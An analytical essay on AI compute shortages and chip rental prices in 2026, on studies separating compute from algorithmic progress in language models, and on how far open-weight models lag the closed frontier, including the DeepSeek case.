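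Once the largest developers can no longer take a larger share of the industry's compute, theirs can grow fourfold a year only if the whole industry's does. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and over $9 trillion in 2029, roughly 8 or 9% of world output. Unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, the largest developers' compute will grow more slowly by then. Models could still improve, since even constant spending would keep adding better chips.

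### Whether the shortage will last

In the first half of 2026, buyers wanted more compute than they could get. Rental prices for chips rose about 30% in the months to May. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their usage limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant surged. Subscription prices are fixed, so a company that doesn't want to raise them has to ration use when demand jumps.

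Prices were still high in the autumn. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. A one-year rental of an H100, for example, fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. But in late November 2026 the H200, a version of the same chip with more memory, rented for $6.53 an hour. The contracts may not be strictly comparable, but differences between them can't fully explain a threefold gap in price.

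Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) argues that the shortage could get worse. It estimates that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The figure depends mostly on how much text the model has to read for each request. If the world's software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, demand might be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. These ranges overlap too much to establish a shortage. The growth rates are more worrying, because capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and the industry as a whole process has grown about tenfold a year. If both trends continued, demand that started at a tenth of capacity would catch up in about two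 years.

However, token counts are a poor measure of demand for large models. They include the output of small, cheap models, and falling prices account for some of the growth. If a shortage makes the best models expensive, Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller ones, which improve quickly enough to match today's best before long.

The five hyperscalers were on course to spend $770 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, calls the shortage transitory in *Ways to think about token pricing*. He points to this spending and to rapid gains in efficiency, and argues that the crunch of early 2026 came from sudden demand for one use, software development. A surge from a single use is a good reason not to extrapolate tenfold growth, but demand for other uses could rise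 just as suddenly.

The spending depends on investors. In June Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need outside money or savings. If investors lost confidence, the companies would build fewer data centres, and the shortage could last longer.

In November, however, rents began to fall and worries about a glut of computing power seemed to be growing, according to Cailian Press's *SpaceX Reportedly Cuts Blackwell GPU Rents by up to About 35%* (2026). SpaceX, which rents out data centres and runs its own AI developer, cut the price of small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour per chip to $10–12, about what its largest customers pay. Small customers had apparently been paying extra because they couldn't find chips elsewhere. Anthropic also decided not to renew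 its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. An index of actual transactions showed H200 rents down 16% from their peak earlier that month and rents for the B300, a Blackwell chip, down 24% from mid-October.

A few weeks of falling rents after a long rise may not mean much. By 28 November the B200, another Blackwell chip, rented for $9.52 an hour, up 4.7% on the week, while the B300's rent was still falling (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). Memory was not getting cheaper either. The research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, to rise another 15–20% in the fourth quarter (Park, *Third-Quarter DRAM Revenue Up 24.5%*, 2026). That would be less than the third-quarter rise, partly because long-term contracts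 cap the price of about half of all purchases.

In reply to the reports, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Almost any data centre can supply the few dozen chips needed to run a finished model, but most can't supply the tens of thousands of tightly connected chips needed for frontier training. If Musk is right, the shortage could end for companies that only run models but continue for those that train them.

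## How much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from shared knowledge

A developer that can't get a large training cluster might still keep up if better methods compensated for the missing chips. Several groups have tried to measure how far better methods can do this.

### A comparison of 809 models

The most direct test comes from three researchers at MIT. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They recorded each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and estimated its training compute by a standard rule, six operations per weight for every token of training text. Then they fitted one equation to all the models:

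ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. The coefficient 0.79 means that ten times the compute raises a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The period effect is the same for every model released at about the same time, so it measures methods that the whole field had learned. The developer effect measures what one company does better than others with equal compute, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

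Dividing an effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent difference in compute, in factors of ten. The period effect is 0.69 higher for the last months of the sample than for the first, so a developer in the first months would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the last months (0.69 ÷ 0.79 is 0.88 factors of ten). Efficiency also varied widely among developers. By the same conversion, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times.

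Whether these advantages matter depends on what a developer is trying to build. The table shows how much each cause contributed, in log-odds, to the improvement in the best model and to the decrease in the size of the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
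| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Effect of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effect of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, and this growth alone accounts for more than all of the improvement there. Mertens and colleagues calculate that compute explained 77% of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. Below the frontier, progress came from better methods. The compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

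The frontier result depends on guesses about undisclosed training compute. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4.5, and the one in the table, from the website LifeArchitect.ai, is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch's list. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the same coefficient puts compute's contribution at 2.2 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the improvement. Compute also remains the largest factor at the frontier when the researchers drop the 16 models whose figures come from LifeArchitect.ai.

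The 50-fold saving is probably an overestimate. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a bigger model and training what remained to imitate the original, and the formula counts only the compute used for that training. A developer without the bigger model could not have made Minitron this way with the same compute.

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in score, and almost half of the variation is specific to the individual model. But many of the 809 are variants that people made by training a published model a little further. In the data, these variants have the same or nearly the same compute as their parent, so compute cannot explain why one scores higher than another.

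A more serious limit is that the study leaves out reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and long answers both take compute, but in an equation that includes only training text and model size, the gain would appear to come from something else. When Mertens and colleagues add the ten reasoning models they had excluded, they find that frontier progress depends less on scale, although scale is still the main factor.

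### Why several estimates come out near threefold a year

Researchers measure improvements in methods as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs 10^21 operations to match the performance an old one reached with 10^22, the gain is tenfold. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024), which used over 200 published models to fit an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and date. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year and a gain of some 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

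Over roughly the same years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about ten-million-fold, or seven factors of ten. Methods contributed a little over four factors of ten, so on these figures they supplied nearly two fifths of the progress.

Other estimates are close to this one. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that methods improve about fourfold a year. A group at MIT found that running models of a given quality becomes about three times as efficient each year. The 7.5-fold shared gain in the study of 809 models equals about 3.5-fold a year, although nearly all of it came between the first and second periods rather than between the second and third.

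Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he is no expert on training language models, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the estimates agree by coincidence. Ho and colleagues estimated the efficiency of training. Amodei probably included improvements that keep chips busy as clusters grow, which an outsider would already have counted as added compute. The MIT figure measures the cost of answers, which Byrnes thinks falls mainly because developers use their best models to train small ones. If he is right, the threefold rate for answers depends on someone continuing to build larger models. He puts the gain from better learning methods since 2018 at under tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the switch to the Transformer and one later correction.

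His objection to the first estimate draws on experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the Transformer itself, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the standard design for text before 2017. Generous allowances for better data and other things the group hadn't tested brought the total to 76, still far below 22,000.

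The group then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Extrapolating that trend to the larger compute budgets of 2023 gives a gain of 352 times for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. A correction in 2022 to the way developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data contributed a factor of 3.7, and all other changes together contributed 2.6. The product is about 3,400, and the published figure is 6.5 times larger. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the measured trend would change the 352 a lot.

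If a method's advantage grows with scale, a yearly rate of progress in methods can mislead. Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10^20 operations and 100 times as efficient in a run of 10^24. A developer adopts the new design at the smaller scale, then spends five years only adding chips until it reaches the larger one. Its efficiency relative to the old design has risen tenfold, but its progress relative to the new design is zero, because nobody has invented anything in that time.

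This criticism has less force for measurements over short periods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the better model, so the company would report a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. At the 2025 budget, the gain from the new methods might have been 2.5-fold. Compute grows only a few-fold in a year, so scale has little room to inflate the result, though it has far more over a decade.

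Data may matter more than design, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on every combination of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations per run. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text probably helps large models less, and that the main value of better designs was to make very large runs possible.

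All the recipes and texts in that experiment were public, so anyone could have achieved the 44-fold gain. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a published method helps a developer with a large cluster more than one with a small cluster, so freely shared knowledge can still widen the gap between them. This would also explain how compute can dominate at the frontier while methods improve quickly, since the leading developers all have the common methods.

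### What it costs to invent a method

Finding new methods usually takes experiments on chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much computing these experiments use. He listed 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek used in the first stage of training for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open-weight models of 2024. He then added up the operations in the experiments from the paper that introduced each method, where the paper gave enough detail.

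Some of the inventions took very little computation. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, which one H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could repeat in a day and a half. Nine of the 36 inventions needed almost no training because they do the same mathematics faster. Their inventors only had to check the speed, though that can take many chips at once.

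Barnett then simulated caps on compute. About half of the inventions would still have been possible under either of two limits: the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or eight H100s. He concludes that even strict caps would not dramatically slow the discovery of methods, and that export controls on chips probably won't do so in rival countries.

The requirements are rising, however. Among inventions that needed a significant amount of training, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. Chips became only about 1.3 times more cost-effective each year, so researchers were also spending more money. If the trends continued to 2028, the typical invention would take about 1,000 H100s, and caps at that level might start to limit this research.

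OpenAI spent billions of dollars on experiments and unreleased models in 2024, which seems hard to explain if half of the important inventions needed no more than eight good chips.

Part of the answer is that Barnett counted only successes. A published experiment that used eight chips may have followed fifty unreported failures. He also left out later tests of whether an invention still works in a large model. Such tests are expensive, and Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to think developers can't avoid them. If some methods help only at scale, small experiments will make them look mediocre or even harmful. The 2022 correction is a likely example. Byrnes suggests that it took years to appear because the mistake made little difference in small runs and exposing it took many large ones.

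So a university group with eight chips can still think of the next important method, but it is much less able to show that the method works in a frontier model. A company with a large cluster can read the group's paper and run that test itself. Barnett's sample covers only open models, so it would not show the methods that such companies discover and keep secret.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

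A developer short of compute could hire more researchers and plan each experiment more carefully. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. The version in Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, has a constant elasticity of substitution. With *K* for research compute, *L* for researchers' work and *F* for effective research effort, it is

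F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.

Suppose γ = ½ and we start with one unit of each input, so that *F* = 1. We then multiply the number of researchers by 100 without adding chips.

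- *Researchers can replace chips (σ = 2).* The formula becomes F = (½√K + ½√L)², which gives (0.5 + 5)², or about 30. Doubling the chips as well raises it only to about 33.
- *Compute is the bottleneck (σ = ½).* The formula becomes F = 1 ÷ (½/K + ½/L), which gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. No number of researchers could bring it above 2. Doubling the chips raises it to 3.9.

In the second case a talented team with few chips soon gets stuck, and so would a million artificial researchers. That is why Whitfill and Wu wanted to know σ. They were studying whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress explode on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, methods of quality *A* improve at the rate

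dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ describes whether existing knowledge makes further improvement easier or harder, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. Better methods let more artificial researchers run on the same chips, so *L* grows with *A*. If σ is above 1, effort keeps growing too, and progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, effort approaches a limit, and an explosion requires φ greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

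They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a sample of 27 company-years. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. A simple regression of compute per employee on relative prices gives σ = 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

The second version assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments run at close to the size of a frontier model. Frontier models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each operation became cheaper. Yet the companies' spending kept shifting towards compute. This version gives an estimate of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

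The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research budget in 2024 implies that research compute was closer to nine times training compute. This error would affect σ if the true ratio changed over the years, but not if it stayed constant. The problem is worst for the second version, which depends on how many frontier experiments a company can run, because a fixed ratio makes that number the same for every company in every year. The finding that the value of some methods becomes clear only at scale favours the second version, but it doesn't establish how close to the frontier the experiments have to be.

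### AI systems as researchers

By 2026 developers were using AI systems for much of their own work, which provided some evidence of what happens when research labour becomes cheap. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Pachocki acknowledged that the record would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but he wanted developers to have a common measure for safety rules.

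METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss (strictly, the logarithm of perplexity) fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

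AI research assistants might have caused this, but there are other possible explanations. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. A model released around the time of the break combined the research accumulated over those years, and the company could then apply compute it had been unable to use. If this explanation is right, the fast decline is a one-off recovery. The record covers only 13 models, too few to rule this out.

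Pretraining loss also doesn't capture whatever reinforcement learning adds, as Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's own curve. Broader indices of capability show accelerations too, but their cause is just as uncertain. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another pseudonymous writer observes that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. AI systems were not good enough in 2024 to have caused the first speedup, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic's speedup may have come from making the same switch a year later.

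Evidence from inside the companies is more direct. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa infers in a METR *Note* that individual researchers have become more than twice as productive. But more code does not necessarily mean better methods. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that its progress had not sped up significantly. It credited one new model's above-trend result to more compute and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, so Google's own account of AI's contribution is unsettled.

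Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress, and argues that this rules out the most pessimistic views about compute. If σ were zero, extra labour would have achieved nothing. Compute could still become a bottleneck later. In the worked example with σ = ½, effort can almost double before it stalls, so a twofold speed-up could be just below the limit.

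Unlike human researchers, artificial researchers run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats the compute that runs them as a separate possible bottleneck, alongside the compute for experiments and for training the next model. A developer that automates its research can turn compute into new methods without first recruiting people to find them. Its competitors may learn those methods later, but in the meantime the developer with the most chips can run the most artificial researchers.

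## How quickly rivals catch up with the frontier

How long such a head start lasts depends on how fast knowledge and capability spread. Knowledge has spread when other developers know how to build a model like the leader's, and capability has spread when other people have a model that can do the same work. A paper on a new training method spreads knowledge immediately, but its readers gain no capability until one of them trains a model, which can take months. Publishing a model's weights spreads capability immediately but reveals little about how to build such a model.

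### The channels

When a developer publishes a method, every rival can use it, including those with more compute. DeepSeek, for example, published two methods that a company with ten times its compute can also use: multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the working memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute.

People who change employers also spread unpublished methods, both to and from the leading companies. Epoch AI notes that researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer with less compute, while others leave universities for the large companies. The leaders can pay more. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

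Rivals can learn a lot from a product even without leaks. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, several laboratories had their own within months, some trained with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because people are willing to put real effort into something once they have seen that it is possible.

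Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can also teach a model to reason if the answers include the reasoning steps. (The term originally meant training on the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next word, which outsiders rarely see.) Distillation passes on capability without showing the imitator's engineers how the leader trained its model.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, the recipient gets the finished model and doesn't have to train anything.

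### The access effect and the performance effect

Even without leaks or imitation, old capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a small model. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and current methods turn those operations into a performance of

p = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

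*f*ₕ rises over time as chips improve, and *f*ₐ rises as methods improve. A given level of performance therefore takes less investment, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given investment also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, an example of the access effect. But a company still willing to spend $1,000 in 2021 could train a better program than it could have in 2017, and a company that spent millions could do better still.

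Suppose that a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, that both can use the same methods, and that these methods become three times as efficient every year, in line with several of the estimates above. If the follower's budget stays flat, it reaches the leader's present level when efficiency has risen tenfold:

3^*t* = 10, so *t* = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If the follower's compute also quadruples every year, its effective compute (operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows 12-fold a year, and it needs only ln 10 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months. The leader doesn't stand still in the meantime. If its compute quadruples too, effective compute develops as follows, with the leader's present level set at 100:

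| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 10 |
| After 11 months | 1,000 | 100 |
| After 22 months | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The follower is always 11 months behind and always has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. A lag can therefore be short even when the gap is large, as long as both are moving fast. If compute stopped growing for both, the same tenfold gap would be a lag of 2.1 years, although the follower would be no worse off relative to the leader.

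Pilz and colleagues think that real leaders do better than this, because they have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret. In some applications, though, extra performance stops mattering. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing by improving on that. But where models compete directly, as in financial trading, a slightly better one can take most of the profit.

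For dangerous capabilities, a model's absolute level matters most. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* gives an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. An attacker who can do this has little reason to care that closed models are better. The lag still matters to defenders, because it is the time they have to find and repair weaknesses first, using the better models.

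### Measured lags

Most measurements compare the best open-weight model with the best closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. The developers of leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese companies with much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, so this is a fair proxy for comparing followers with leaders.

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka applied a simpler rule to a different index and counted the days since a closed model first reached the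 open-weight model's score. Two other comparisons cover only cyberattack skills: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Alexander Barry.

| What was compared | When | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
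| General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| General capability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

The estimates differ partly because of statistical choices. Epoch AI's average is four months when it counts a near-tie as catching up, but six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed one.

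The lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. On 4 November, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

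The choice of tests probably matters more. Developers can build training tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, but this is harder with a private one, whose questions they have never seen. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that its own figure may therefore be too low. In 2026 the lag was roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The seven-month lag on furniture assembly fits this pattern, since few developers would train a model specifically for that task.

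Followers also seem to catch up faster on short tasks than on long ones. AISI gave models 70 narrow cyber tasks, such as finding a particular weakness in a program, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI has fewer of these simulations and regards them as weaker evidence. A model may stall in them either because it lacks a cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

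In AISI's tests, the cyber lag was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and it had since narrowed. But GLM-5.2 was catching up with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its result didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match those jumps. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models.

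It is unclear whether followers are catching up faster overall. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. They took 8.5 months for reasoning models. For agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, they took 4.8 or 6 months, depending on whether one counts from Anthropic's model or OpenAI's. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, but three eras are few, and the result depends on where one era is taken to end. Epoch AI's average lag, which doesn't depend on choosing a starting model, rose from three months to four. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai and has no obvious reason to overstate his American rivals' lead, said that the gap may be widening.

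All these measurements run from one public release to another, and companies often have a model for months before they release it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before it came out. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which was 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5. To find the true lag, one has to add the leader's delay and subtract the follower's:

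true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the measured lag is 93 days, the leader waits 114 days before releasing its model, and the follower releases immediately, the true lag is 207 days, or almost seven months. Followers also test their models before release, so this is an upper bound for that case. But some models are never released, and public comparisons can't include them.

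Raschka's figures also suggest that compute alone isn't enough to keep up. The best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier and about three months behind Moonshot's model. Amazon rents out many of its AI chips, but it owns so many that it could very likely have found as many for Ergo as Moonshot had.

### DeepSeek in 2024 and 2025

The best-known case of catching up began in December 2024, when DeepSeek released its V3 model with open weights. Cloutier and colleagues give V3 94.1 points on a composite of four tests, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, which had been OpenAI's main model since May. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 was 130 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many.

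Shares in companies that depended on AI spending fell sharply and then quickly recovered. Much of the excitement was about the $5.6 million that DeepSeek had reported as V3's training cost. That figure is believable for a final training run. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations. By Denain and Wu's formula, that many operations would cost about $5.6 million on H100-class chips running at a third of peak speed, at $2 per chip-hour.

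The cost of DeepSeek V3's final training run understates the cost of developing the model. If final runs took the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at Z.ai and MiniMax, the computing for V3 cost roughly $25 million to $45 million, before salaries. That is still under 1% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, but OpenAI's spending also covered finding out that reasoning models worked.

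R1 narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In Cloutier and colleagues' tests, it was 12.1 points behind OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek made up the difference with an updated version in May 2025, but by then OpenAI and Google had better models. DeepSeek kept improving with hardly any more training compute, which is a clear example of the performance effect. V3.2, from December 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 operations, only 27% more than the original V3, and scored 13 points higher on Epoch AI's index. (GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.) Most of DeepSeek's gain probably came from the switch to reasoning, which OpenAI had made first.

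The episode also led several Chinese developers to start publishing their model weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, mentioned DeepSeek when it reversed its policy.

### Whether shortcuts can replace compute

DeepSeek's success raises the question of how far a developer can get with a tenth of the leaders' compute. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In the April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers three ways to make up for having less compute. He asks whether each one helps developers with little compute more than it helps the leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

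The first way to catch up is to invent better methods. Having little compute encourages developers to use it efficiently, and those with small training runs lose less when a risky idea fails. But leaders can run more experiments, hire more of the best researchers and gain more from methods that work best at scale. The Transformer, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Ho thinks that invention favours the leaders, if anyone.

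Followers can also copy what the leaders have invented. This saves them some failed experiments, but evidently not most, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. Copying also takes time, since even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release might need three months to train its own. The leaders copy too, especially from developers that publish their methods. Ho doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference.

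Distillation is more promising, since a leader has no stronger model to distil from. DeepSeek used R1 to train a series of smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
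| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation works remarkably well on MATH, where the smallest distilled model keeps 86% of R1's score. But judging by GPQA, where guessing among four answers earns 25%, the same model has learned very little. Estimates of how much compute distillation saves therefore depend heavily on the test. Ho guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. His evidence is loose, and includes Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training text, partly thanks to distillation.

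Distillation has limits that more data won't remove. A much smaller model can't store all the knowledge in a large one. Models trained by imitation may do well on the tests they were prepared for and badly on other tasks. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to require reinforcement learning, which the follower has to do at its own expense. Ho concludes that distillation could narrow a tenfold gap several-fold but probably couldn't close it.

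Comparing two models gives a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as many. They score 150.0 and 148.2 on Epoch's index, a difference within the margin of error. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, progress in the less than six months between the releases would account for a factor of about 1.7 in the difference in compute, leaving a factor of nearly 7 due to other causes.

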